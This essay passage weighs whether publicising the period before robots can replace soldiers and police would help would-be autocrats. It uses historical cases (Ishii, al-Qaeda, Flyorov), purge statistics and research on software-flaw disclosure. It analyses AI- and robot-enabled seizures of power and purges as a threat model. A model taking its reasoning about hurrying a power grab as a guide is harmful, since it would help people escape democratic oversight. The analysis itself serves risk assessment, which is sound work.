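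Many people apply this test separately, and some of them will get it wrong. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning people can each release a piece of information, and each independently but imperfectly estimates whether releasing it would do more good than harm. Any one of them can release it alone, so the decision effectively falls to the most optimistic, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the harm.

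Suppose publication would do more harm than good, but each of ten people has a 5% chance of thinking otherwise and publishing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty people, it is about 92%. The real chance would be lower to the extent that they had read the same arguments and tended to make the same mistakes.

Physicists faced this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish their results on uranium fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then saw little point in withholding their own results.

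Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, for example by consulting the others first or treating their silence as evidence. They also noted that the curse can work in reverse when any one person can block a publication, because the most pessimistic person then decides and a useful warning may never appear.

For warnings about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police, the unilateralist's curse matters most for details that are still private. So much about AI and seizures of power is already public that a writer can't keep the general idea from anyone by staying quiet. But one careless engineer could publish a way to evade a safeguard that everyone else had agreed to keep secret.

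### Ishii and the ban on germ weapons

In June 1925, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. According to a well-known story, Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, read a report on the protocol by his country's delegation and reasoned that germ weapons must have great potential, or nobody would have banned them. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review article, tells the story as fact and adds that Ishii then studied other countries' efforts, concluded that Japan risked falling behind, and won over the army's leaders.

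From 1932, Ishii set up laboratories in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. They grew into Unit 731, which had about 3,000 staff at a complex outside Harbin, where an estimated 3,000 prisoners died. Japan's germ attacks, mostly in China, caused tens to hundreds of thousands of casualties, largely among civilians.

The inference from the ban is much less certain. The review cites no document for it, and the history *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* introduces the same story with "It is said". Ishii was also lobbying for a programme, so the ban would have been a useful argument for him whether or not it had convinced him.

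The inference was poor. According to an account published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the United States had proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, which armies had just used on a huge scale. France suggested a protocol against using gas, and Poland proposed extending it to bacteria. Banning germ weapons showed that governments feared them, or at least didn't mind giving them up, and a weapon is easiest to give up when nobody expects it to work.

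Ishii also had other sources for the idea. German agents had tried to infect enemy horses during the First World War, apparently without success, and the review dates the Soviet germ-weapons programme to 1925. He also needed money, patrons and a hidden place to experiment on prisoners, and the occupation of Manchuria gave him the place. The ban was probably a prompt or a talking point, and Japan might well have had a similar programme without it.

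The Protocol belonged to the laws of war and, as Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, did not itself restrict acquiring or stockpiling the weapons it covered. Japan didn't ratify even this limited ban until 1970. So the Protocol could draw Ishii's attention to germ weapons while doing almost nothing to stop him from developing them.

A law on armed robots would have the same fault if it forbade their use against citizens but let a president buy and command as many as the budget allowed. Requiring the legislature's consent for each purchase would draw just as much attention to the robots' value, but it would also make it harder for the president to acquire them. Weak rules can still be worth having because of what they lead to. Zanders credits the Protocol with preparing the way for the later elimination of both kinds of weapon, though this took decades.

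### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-documented of the three cases is al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who had been reading a book on the subject, wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. He said that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The message was on a computer that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quotes it at length.

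This is unusually direct evidence. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no reason to posture for Americans. But he wanted Atif to support a project, and citing the enemy's fear was a good way to persuade him.

It is less clear which warnings he had in mind. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, connects the remark with a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Leitenberg considers this a great exaggeration. A photograph of Cohen with the bag also allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

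Other evidence makes it unlikely that al-Qaeda's interest came entirely from its enemies. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the organisation that al-Qaeda formalized in the early 1990s already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction. In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's weapons work to its leaders' long-standing ambition. Leitenberg dates the biological work to 1997 or 1998, before the message but possibly after Cohen's broadcast.

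About six weeks before Zawahiri's message, Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported in a press article, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*, that the group already had such weapons. The claim came from the confessions of defendants before an Egyptian military court, and confessions of that sort are weak evidence. Zawahiri's message lists elementary facts he had just learned from the book, which suggests that the claim was false.

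Most likely, al-Qaeda's leaders wanted mass-casualty weapons anyway, and American warnings steered them towards biological ones. This fits the idea of an attention hazard well, because biological weapons had been publicly known for decades and the warnings made them stand out among many other options.

The project the warnings prompted was a failure. It began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist who worked for it couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had made little progress before the invasion ended the work in Afghanistan. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had believed before the war, but Leitenberg judged that al-Qaeda apparently never obtained the pathogens.

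The papers found in Afghanistan also bear on SIPRI's defence of openness. Leitenberg reports that the works listed in them included SIPRI's own volumes on chemical and biological warfare. SIPRI had reasoned that governments would find things out for themselves, and it may have been right about governments. Thirty years later, however, one of the interested readers was al-Qaeda, a small group with no research staff. The volumes don't seem to have helped it much, but a writer who considers only what governments already know can overlook such readers.

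Exaggeration made matters worse. Zawahiri was impressed by the claim that such weapons were simple to make, which his own group's experience contradicted. Bostrom's definition of information hazards leaves out false claims like this one because it covers only true information. A campaigner could repeat the mistake by announcing that a few hundred robots would let almost anyone take a capital city. A would-be autocrat who believed this might only waste money, but might also attempt a coup that fails after killing many people. Campaigners would be more accurate and tempt fewer people if they described how often robots break down, lose their radio links and need human help.

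### Flyorov and the silent journals

After the failed attempt of 1939, American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work in nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

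Popular accounts give this moment great weight. Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes foreign journals reaching Flyorov, then a Red Army lieutenant, by a quirk of fate, and says he saw in them what another reader would have missed. Flyorov does appear to have made this inference, which David Holloway describes in his history *Stalin and the Bomb*, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books. But he had already been trying to convince colleagues and officials that nuclear research should resume, and the missing papers made him more determined. The reviewer adds that it isn't clear whether the letter alone would have made any difference.

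Soviet scientists had learned a good deal while physicists in other countries were still publishing. A 1940 article in the *New York Times* alerted them to the American and German nuclear programmes, according to a note on Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In February 1941, V. A. Maslov urged the government to use atomic energy for military purposes, relying on recent research papers, most of them from abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). His letter came more than a year before Flyorov's.

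Spies then supplied information that the journals had stopped publishing. In September 1941 one of them confirmed from London that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and Soviet intelligence also obtained the British scientific committee's report that a bomb was feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* credits such secret reports with raising the Kremlin's interest. An archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, also gives some of the credit to Soviet scientists. On this evidence, the Soviet government had already learned from its spies what Flyorov worked out by reasoning.

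Stalin approved only a small atomic bomb programme in late 1942 or early 1943. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. Bostrom notes that merely showing that a weapon is possible can give others valuable information, and Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible. The same may be true of robots. Rulers will probably learn more from the first government that uses robots to clear a square after its soldiers have refused than from any number of articles about the period before robots can replace them.

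Flyorov's inference is still important because it shows that silence can be evidence. He was right, but the journals' silence was weaker evidence than the legend suggests, because it had a good innocent explanation. Physicists everywhere were leaving their research for war work, and Soviet nuclear research had itself stopped in 1941 for this reason. Suppose Flyorov began with a 20% belief in a secret American project, and such a project would silence the journals with 90% probability. If they would otherwise have fallen silent only 10% of the time, his belief should have risen to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the war alone would have silenced them half the time, his belief should have risen only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.40), or 31%.

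Readers get this kind of clue only when past practice changes. If physicists had never published on fission, Flyorov could have inferred nothing from their silence in 1942. The clue is most useful to specialists, who know what would normally be published. If researchers who have written for years about robots and coups all stopped in the same month, or a government suddenly classified its forecasts of robot production, voters would hardly notice, but a foreign intelligence service or a president's technical adviser might notice and could infer that the dates had moved closer.

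Open suppression is even easier to notice. Bostrom observes that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Continuing to publish while leaving out a dangerous detail attracts less attention, and software companies have long used this kind of limited and staged disclosure.

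### Who would learn something new

Rulers have long known the value of force that obeys them. Byzantine emperors employed the Varangians, a guard of foreigners with few local loyalties. Ottoman sultans built up the janissaries, an infantry corps originally recruited from boys taken from Christian families. In 1622, however, janissaries overthrew Osman II, who was murdered soon afterwards. A president doesn't need to read an essay to see the appeal of guards who can't change sides, and companies selling robots could also point it out. Sitting rulers are therefore likely to learn little from published warnings.

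This reply is weaker when the information is about timing. Soviet physicists had discussed chain reactions before the war, but most experts expected practical results to take a long time. The secret reports of 1941 mattered because they suggested that other governments thought a bomb could be built fairly soon. Likewise, a ruler may have understood the value of a robot guard for years but expected it to arrive under a successor. That ruler would learn something new from a credible forecast that it will be available in four years, and would learn more if the forecaster knew more about unreleased systems.

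The reply also assumes that only a ruler's beliefs matter. Ishii, Zawahiri and Flyorov were all subordinates or colleagues trying to persuade somebody else, and each could point to what foreigners feared, banned or hid. A president who has known about robot guards for years might still ignore them until an ambitious security adviser asks for funding and cites articles warning about them. In that case, publicity would have given the adviser an argument, even though the president already knew about the robots.

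People who never thought of themselves as contenders for power may learn the most from these warnings. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed many soldiers to follow them, which ruled out nearly everybody. If a handful of people could run an army of machines, the contenders could include the head of a robot manufacturer, the official who manages a defence ministry's software and the commander of a small drone unit. These people are also more likely than most to read about AI and robots.

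Learning of an opportunity doesn't create the wish to use it, and most people in a position to seize power with robots would presumably be appalled by the idea. Al-Qaeda had the motive, but the project that the warnings led to failed because the group lacked the means. The worry is that a company head with access to every robot's software might already have the means.

The harm from inspiring newcomers depends heavily on their ability. In the earlier illustrative calculation, five newcomers for every ten existing aspirants would cancel the benefit of publicity, but only if they were as likely to succeed as the existing aspirants. If each newcomer had only a 10% chance of success, it would take about 24. A campaign that inspires a few amateurs would probably still do more good than harm, but one that gives the idea to five people who control large numbers of robots might not.

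## Statistical studies of when rulers purge officers and buy tools of control

Unlike stories such as Ishii's, statistical studies include quiet years as well as dramatic ones. Political scientists and economists have used them to find what usually comes before a purge, a police contract or a war. None of these researchers measured publicity, but they measured things publicity might change, such as how well officers could resist a purge.

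### When dictators purge their officers

Sudduth tested the model described earlier on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Sudduth used news reports and country histories to record each year in which a leader dismissed, replaced or demoted people with access to armed force, including civilian defence and interior ministers. A removal counted as a purge if the victims were popular enough with their colleagues to threaten the leader, had criticised his policies or had allegedly plotted against him. Removals for incompetence alone didn't count, nor did punishing officers who had fought the leader during the coup that brought him to power. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

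The model predicts purges when officers are temporarily weak, but nobody can directly observe a coup's chance of success. Sudduth therefore looked at the years just after a coup. A successful coup shows that enough armed people support the new leader, so officers who might have joined a plot against him hesitate. As time passes, the coup becomes weaker evidence of his support, and they become more willing to plot. In Sudan, for example, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, organised his own coup, but other officers refused to join and it failed.

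The records fit this account. In their first year, leaders who had taken power in a coup had about one-third the odds of being overthrown and about three times the odds of purging officers, compared with other dictators. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) For example, if another dictator had a 4% chance of purging officers that year, a leader fresh from a coup would have had about an 11% chance. The difference in the risk of being overthrown lasted about three years, and the difference in purges lasted about six.

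Sudduth also estimated each leader's yearly risk of losing power in a coup and compared it with the usual level in that country. When the risk was lower than usual, purges were more likely and reached higher-ranking officers. The two tests overlap because the estimated risk depends partly on whether the leader took power in a coup and how long ago.

The table converts Sudduth's results into changes in the odds of a purge, with other conditions held constant.

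| Circumstance | Odds of a purge, compared with otherwise |
|---|---|
| Leader took power in a coup, first year | 3.0 times |
| Leader took power in a coup, fifth year | 1.6 times |
| Leader has already survived a coup attempt | 2.1 times |
| Country is at war with another state | 1.9 times |
| Coup risk is one percentage point below the country's usual level | about 1.1 times |

The last effect is modest. A typical leader's estimated risk was below 3% a year, so it had little room to fall.

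To check whether new leaders were simply clearing out the previous government's supporters, Sudduth repeated the test without those cases. Leaders fresh from a coup still had about 2.4 times the odds of a purge. Dictators who had come to power by other means were least likely to purge officers at the start, when their own risk of being overthrown was highest. That timing is hard to explain if purges only remove the previous government's supporters.

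The claim that a coup makes the next one less likely is less certain. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, cite older work by Londregan and Poole, who found that a successful coup raises the chance of another for up to six years. Both findings could be true, since Sudduth compares leaders by how they took power and finds that the risk starts low and climbs quickly. But if the risk is not actually low at first, the explanation for the early purges is weaker too.

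### Fear and opportunity

Sudduth found that purges were less common when coups were more likely, which suggests that fear alone isn't enough to cause them. Countries with a higher usual risk of coups also had somewhat fewer purges.

This is mildly reassuring about publicity. An article might make a president nervous about the generals, but it wouldn't make them easier to remove. If it also made officers more alert and likely to resist a purge, past behaviour suggests the president would be less likely to try one. The riskiest readers are rulers who already feel safe from their armies, perhaps because they have just won a struggle for power.

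However, Sudduth's data test only part of the reasoning behind the deadline effect. They measure how weak officers were at the time, but not what the ruler expected to happen later, which the deadline effect depends on. Two presidents who face the same risk of a coup today would look identical in the data, even if one of them has read that parliament will restrict armed robots next spring.

The odds of purging officers were twice as high for leaders who had survived a coup attempt. A coup attempt is about as alarming as anything that can happen to a ruler, but a failed one also exposes the plotters and shows that the ruler can beat them. Alarm may therefore lead to a purge mainly when the ruler also has proof of strength, which a magazine article can't provide.

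War raised the odds by nearly as much, possibly because it gives rulers an excuse to reorganise the army around loyalists. Publicity might sometimes provide an excuse too. A president who had long wanted to remove several generals could accuse them of plotting and cite published warnings that officers may attempt a coup before robots replace them.

### How common purges are, and who suffers them

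*Purging Militaries* builds on Sudduth's data with a larger dataset that covers 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries from 1965 to 2005 and contains 1,007 purges. The researchers recorded the date of each purge, the ranks and approximate number of the victims, and whether the ruler arrested or killed anyone. They also included removals for incompetence or crime, and recorded the apparent reason for each, because rulers can present a political purge as a clean-up. Their example is Xi Jinping's treatment of the Chinese military.

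Under this broader definition, purges are common. An average autocracy in Asia, Europe, the Middle East or Africa had about a one in four chance of at least one purge in any year, and one in Latin America had an 18% chance. Leaders who had purged once were likely to purge again. A single purge soon after a burst of articles about robots would therefore be very weak evidence that the articles caused it, particularly if the ruler had purged before.

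Purges also have a drawback while rulers still need human enforcers. In the five years after a ruler removed more than 100 officers, government forces tended to kill fewer civilians. Smaller purges had no clear effect, and even large ones didn't change whether killings happened at all. *Purging Militaries* suggests that purges may leave officers less able to coordinate or less willing to obey. If so, a ruler who purges the army years before the robots arrive may be less able to put down protests in the meantime. Robots would eventually remove this drawback, which gives rulers another reason to wait.

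Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, studied which civilian and military elites dictators purged in 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. Dictators were more likely to purge members of the founding generation, who had entered office alongside them. These elites had bargained for their posts instead of receiving them as favours, had filled their departments with their own supporters and knew one another well enough to plot. Goldring and Matthews found moderate evidence that dictators preferred to imprison them, which keeps them away from their followers without making them martyrs.

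Goldring and Matthews (2023) followed 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through coups. The new dictators purged civilians more often than they purged people who controlled soldiers or police, apparently because they needed those people to defend the regime. But security chiefs who had played a leading part in the coup were more likely to lose their posts than other security chiefs. After the 1968 coup in Iraq, for example, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed General Hardan al-Tikriti and then General Salih Ammash, who had both helped lead it.

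Egypt's new rulers made a similar choice after seizing power in 1952. *Purging to transform the post-colonial state* traces the careers of 674 senior officials and finds that the most senior and those with ties to the deposed king were most likely to be purged. Experienced and university-educated officials were more likely to survive.

In all these cases, rulers seem to have weighed how dangerous a person was against how useful. Even before robots can replace soldiers, AI software that plans operations and tracks whether units obey could make experienced generals less necessary, and so less protected from purges. Twentieth-century data may therefore understate how readily future rulers would purge their security chiefs, with or without publicity.

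### Moving people instead of removing them

A worried ruler can reshuffle ministers, giving them different jobs in the government, instead of purging them. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar 2026) compares reshuffles with dismissals from the cabinet. Its main example is Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus. During the mass protests of 2020, he reassigned the officials who had failed to foresee them, and almost none of the elite deserted him.

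Their data cover 402 leaders in 109 countries from 1967 to 2020. For each year, they calculated what share of the cabinet had left and what share had changed posts, and checked whether the leader lost office the following year. The predicted risk of losing office rose from 6.5% at the lowest rate of dismissals to about 23.5% at the highest, but fell from 12% at the lowest rate of reshuffles to 4% at the highest.

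Baturo and Olar argue that when a ruler dismisses ministers often, the remaining ministers expect to be next and so have a reason to act first. Coup attempts were more common after years with many dismissals. In Angola, President Agostinho Neto dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976 but left him in the upper ranks of the ruling party. Alves had six months to find allies before he launched a coup, which failed only because Cuban troops intervened. Moving ministers to other posts, rather than dismissing them, breaks up their local followings but still leaves them with something to lose.

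These are correlations, and rulers already in trouble may dismiss more people. Baturo and Olar tried to rule this out by controlling for protests, failed coups and economic conditions. They also checked that dismissals didn't predict leaders' deaths from natural causes, which should be unrelated to dismissals. Their measure is rough because it counts a minister who retires or dies as dismissed, and it covers cabinets rather than armies.

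This result is compatible with Sudduth's, because rulers can choose a safe moment for a purge and still suffer if they purge habitually. Baturo and Olar also find that after a failed coup, dismissals no longer harm a leader's survival. A ruler who panicked over an article and began firing people at a bad moment would probably be in more danger afterwards, but the public might not benefit, since the result could be a coup.

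The study suggests that purge counts are an unreliable sign of hurrying. A careful president who expected robots in five years might rotate generals every few months so that none of them built up a following, and the datasets on purges would miss most of these rotations.

### Facial recognition after unrest

The best evidence on how an authoritarian state buys control technology comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and whether it works. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

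The study compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, while allowing for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, police purchases of facial recognition were about 0.20 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 additional events of unrest, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter.

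Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used weather to try to isolate the effect of unrest. On a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people also protest locally, but it has no obvious connection to what the police buy months later. Using only the unrest that weather could explain, the researchers estimated a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method randomly splits the data, and the median estimate over a hundred splits was 0.24. The smaller figures are probably safer to rely on.

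The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. When the weather favoured protest, the increase in unrest was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where police had also built up surveillance cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect wasn't just a result of having a modern local government. The estimate for facial recognition alone is fairly uncertain, but the overall pattern is plausible.

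Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small version of the change under debate, in which machines replace soldiers and police. Software took over some of the surveillance, so the state needed fewer officers for it, but officers still had to make the arrests.

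Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, so officials were mostly reacting to trouble that had already happened. A ruler who hurries to beat a deadline has to act on a forecast, and these officials showed little sign of buying ahead of events. But they were local administrators in a secure one-party state, and they could still buy cameras the next year. A president who expects a new law to block the purchase has a much stronger reason to plan ahead.

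The speed of the reaction is less comforting, because police signed contracts within months of having a reason to buy. A ruler persuaded by an article could presumably order surveillance software just as fast, though robots would take longer to build and deliver.

An article about robots gives police chiefs much less reason to act than a riot does. A riot shows them that their existing methods have failed, and their superiors will want to know what they are doing about it. An article only describes what somebody thinks may happen. But the researchers counted unrest that reached the news, so some officials may have been responding to embarrassing coverage as well as to the protest itself. The weather data can't separate these two causes, because rain that prevents a protest also prevents the news story about it.

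### Expected shifts in power and the start of wars

Research on war comes closest to testing whether expectations make people act early. Most data on military power show only how strong each state was at the time, which is too little to test the theory of preventive war. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a statistical model to predict each state's future power and used the predictions to stand in for what leaders expected.

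They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war went up, other states became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the general idea behind the deadline effect, that people sometimes use an opportunity before it closes. It also supports the fear that officers who expect robots to replace them might act while they still can.

It is less clear whether the finding applies to politics within a country. Intelligence services watch rival armies for decades, but a president has much less information for predicting whether parliament will pass a law on robots. Starting a war is also a public decision that a government can usually carry out, while a coup depends on people who may refuse to take part.

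Bell and Johnson's measure also leaves out the difference that publicity would make. Their predictions come from a model, so a leader who had just read an alarming forecast would receive the same number as one who had not. The result shows that real, foreseeable shifts in power are dangerous, but not how much more dangerous publicity makes them.

### What it would take to measure publicity

Even a researcher with up-to-date records of every purge would struggle to detect an effect of publicity. Suppose there are sixty autocracies, and each has a 25% chance of a purge in any given year. About fifteen would purge officers in the year after a famous article on robots even if no ruler had read it, and chance could easily produce anything from eight to twenty-two. Publicity would have to raise the yearly rate from 25% to about 36% before a single year's total looked unusual. Purges that cluster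 for other reasons, such as a regional war, would make the effect even harder to detect.

A simple count of purges after a publicity campaign would tend to make publicity look worse than it was, because its benefits would be harder to detect than its harms. If a president reads an article and dismisses six generals out of fear, the purge will probably be reported in newspapers and then added to the dataset. But if the generals read the article and are persuaded to insist on keeping a veto over armed robots, and the president gives up on removing the generals, the dataset will show no purge.

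The data also have gaps in coverage that matter. Sudduth had to leave out North Korea, Afghanistan and eight other countries for lack of information, and secretive governments are the most able to hide a robot guard. All the purge data described here cover dictatorships, but elected presidents who want to stay in power are a large part of the worry about AI. *Purging Militaries* calls for data on democracies and mentions Hungary, Turkey and the United States.

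A better test would need an event that changed what rulers expected without changing the balance of power in their own countries. News of a coup in a distant country might do this. The dataset gives the month for all but 87 of its 1,007 purges, so a researcher could check whether rulers with no connection to that country purged officers soon afterwards. But officers read the same news, and some might start plotting because of it, so a ruler's purge could be a response to a real danger as well as to the news.

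## Measured effects of disclosing software flaws

Researchers have measured how attackers and defenders react to news of a software flaw, but nobody has measured how rulers react to articles about robots. Someone who finds a flaw faces much the same choice as someone who wants to publicize the period before robots can replace soldiers and police. Announcing the flaw lets users protect themselves, but it also shows criminals where to attack. Finders disclose thousands of flaws every year, in different ways, and monitoring systems record the attacks that follow, so researchers can compare the effects of disclosure in ways that are impossible with purges or coups.

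### Disclosure policies

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes three policies on disclosing software flaws in *Economics of vulnerability disclosure* (2018). Full disclosure means publishing everything about the flaw immediately, without waiting for the software's maker. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker or a trusted intermediary first, and publishing once a patch (a repair) is ready. Non-disclosure means keeping the flaw secret, perhaps to sell it to criminals or so that a government can use it for spying.

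Coordinated disclosure often comes with a deadline so that the software's maker can't delay a fix indefinitely. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, for example, the security firm modzero publishes a flaw after 90 days, or sooner if a patch appears. It publishes immediately if the maker ignores several messages in the first 14 days, and waits a little past the deadline if the maker has scheduled a patch.

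Keeping a software flaw secret gets riskier with time because somebody else may find it. ENISA cites median estimates that put the chance of rediscovery at about 0.9% within 90 days, 5.8% within a year and 40% within 14 years, although researchers dispute such figures. On these estimates, waiting three months adds far less risk than waiting many years. The basic idea about robots replacing soldiers is much easier to rediscover than a software flaw, since it takes only some thought about who carries out a ruler's orders.

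### How attackers respond

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) starts from a simple model in which an attacker pays a fixed cost to obtain a working method and a small cost for each attempt, and gains from each unprotected machine. Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it, which resembles the learning effect. It also leads users to protect themselves, which makes attacks less rewarding and so resembles the deterrent effect.

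Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at a cost of 0.1 each, gains 1 from each success, and must first spend 300 on a method of attack. If half of all machines have the flaw and none are patched, the attempts bring in 500 − 100 = 400, so attacking is profitable. Once 30% of the vulnerable machines are patched, the attempts bring in only 250, which is less than the method costs, so the attacker gives up. But the patch may also reveal how the flaw works, and if that cuts the cost of a method to 200, attacking becomes profitable again.

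Either effect could be larger in the model, so the researchers collected data from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of the flaws were secret at the time, some were public without a patch, and some were public with one.

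Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per machine per day. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also reveals the flaw, added 0.25, though the true effect could easily be zero. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was a patch, and Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers learn from patches.

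The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. The 0.74 figure averages eight comparisons over time, but the first three account for all of it and the other five roughly cancel out. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself, publication added only about 0.11 attacks, and patches seemed to increase attacks rather than reduce them. The direction of the publication effect is more believable than its size. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, the kind most like a coup.

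Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws made public through full disclosure with those made public through limited disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. They had far more data than the earlier researchers, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. Bhattacharya, in a course summary of the same title, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

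After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more of the firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. In LSE Business Review, the two researchers took this early end as a sign that defenders had protected themselves faster, since attackers abandon methods that stop working. Their earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks in total. Full disclosure seems to have moved attacks forward without adding many.

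Full disclosure did more harm when many other flaws came out at about the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers deliberately strike when security staff are busy. A campaign about armed robots might likewise do more harm during a war or a constitutional crisis, when legislators have little time to act on it and an ambitious president can more easily hide or justify a power grab.

### How fast defenders respond

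Disclosure also puts pressure on software makers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) combined records from a public coordination centre and a security website, and found that makers released patches sooner once a flaw was public. At any given moment, a maker that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw had been disclosed.

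In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that embarrassment pushes makers to write more secure software, and found no good data showing that it does. Faster patches don't quite settle the question, because a company can repair each flaw quickly and keep producing new ones. Schneier on Security's *Economics of Information Security* describes Rescorla's wider argument that a large program contains so many flaws that removing one barely limits an attacker's options. Many attacks, however, rely on published information, so publishing might do more harm than good.

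The same worry applies to safeguards against a robot-backed coup. If a president could get control of robots through the army, the police, the border force or a private contractor, a campaign that closes only one of these routes may achieve little and draw attention to the other three. A rule covering every armed robot in the country would be a better use of the publicity.

Attackers have become much faster since the honeypot study. The security company VulnCheck reported that, among flaws with new evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2025, attackers had exploited 32% on or before the day of publication, up from about 24% in 2024. These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so they are weak evidence about a typical flaw. They do show that the first attackers often know about a flaw before it is published, though others can still learn from the publication.

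In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to an Axios report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote. The signatories evidently thought hospitals and water companies would learn more from the warning than hackers would, which is plausible because hackers already had access to AI tools. But nobody has measured whether the letter made defenders or hackers act faster.

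### Announcing a danger without the method

A warning that a flaw is dangerous doesn't have to explain how to exploit it. Stewart and Cross (2013) write in *Lessons Learned* that the public eventually needs to know when attackers are already using a flaw, but that in most cases nobody should publish the technical details until long after a patch is available.

Two cases suggest that even a warning without technical details carries some risk. In February 2009, rumours spread that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, and Adobe confirmed the flaw on 19 February. The next day, a researcher who wanted to help users detect attacks posted technical details, and widespread attacks began immediately, many days before a patch was ready. When a later flaw was found in Microsoft software, the company and the finder said nothing publicly until the patch was out, and attacks never grew much.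 These are selected cases, and the Acrobat attacks might have spread anyway, but the technical post was probably more harmful than Adobe's confirmation.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also withheld the exact discovery timelines, which might have helped a rival judge how hard the search would be.

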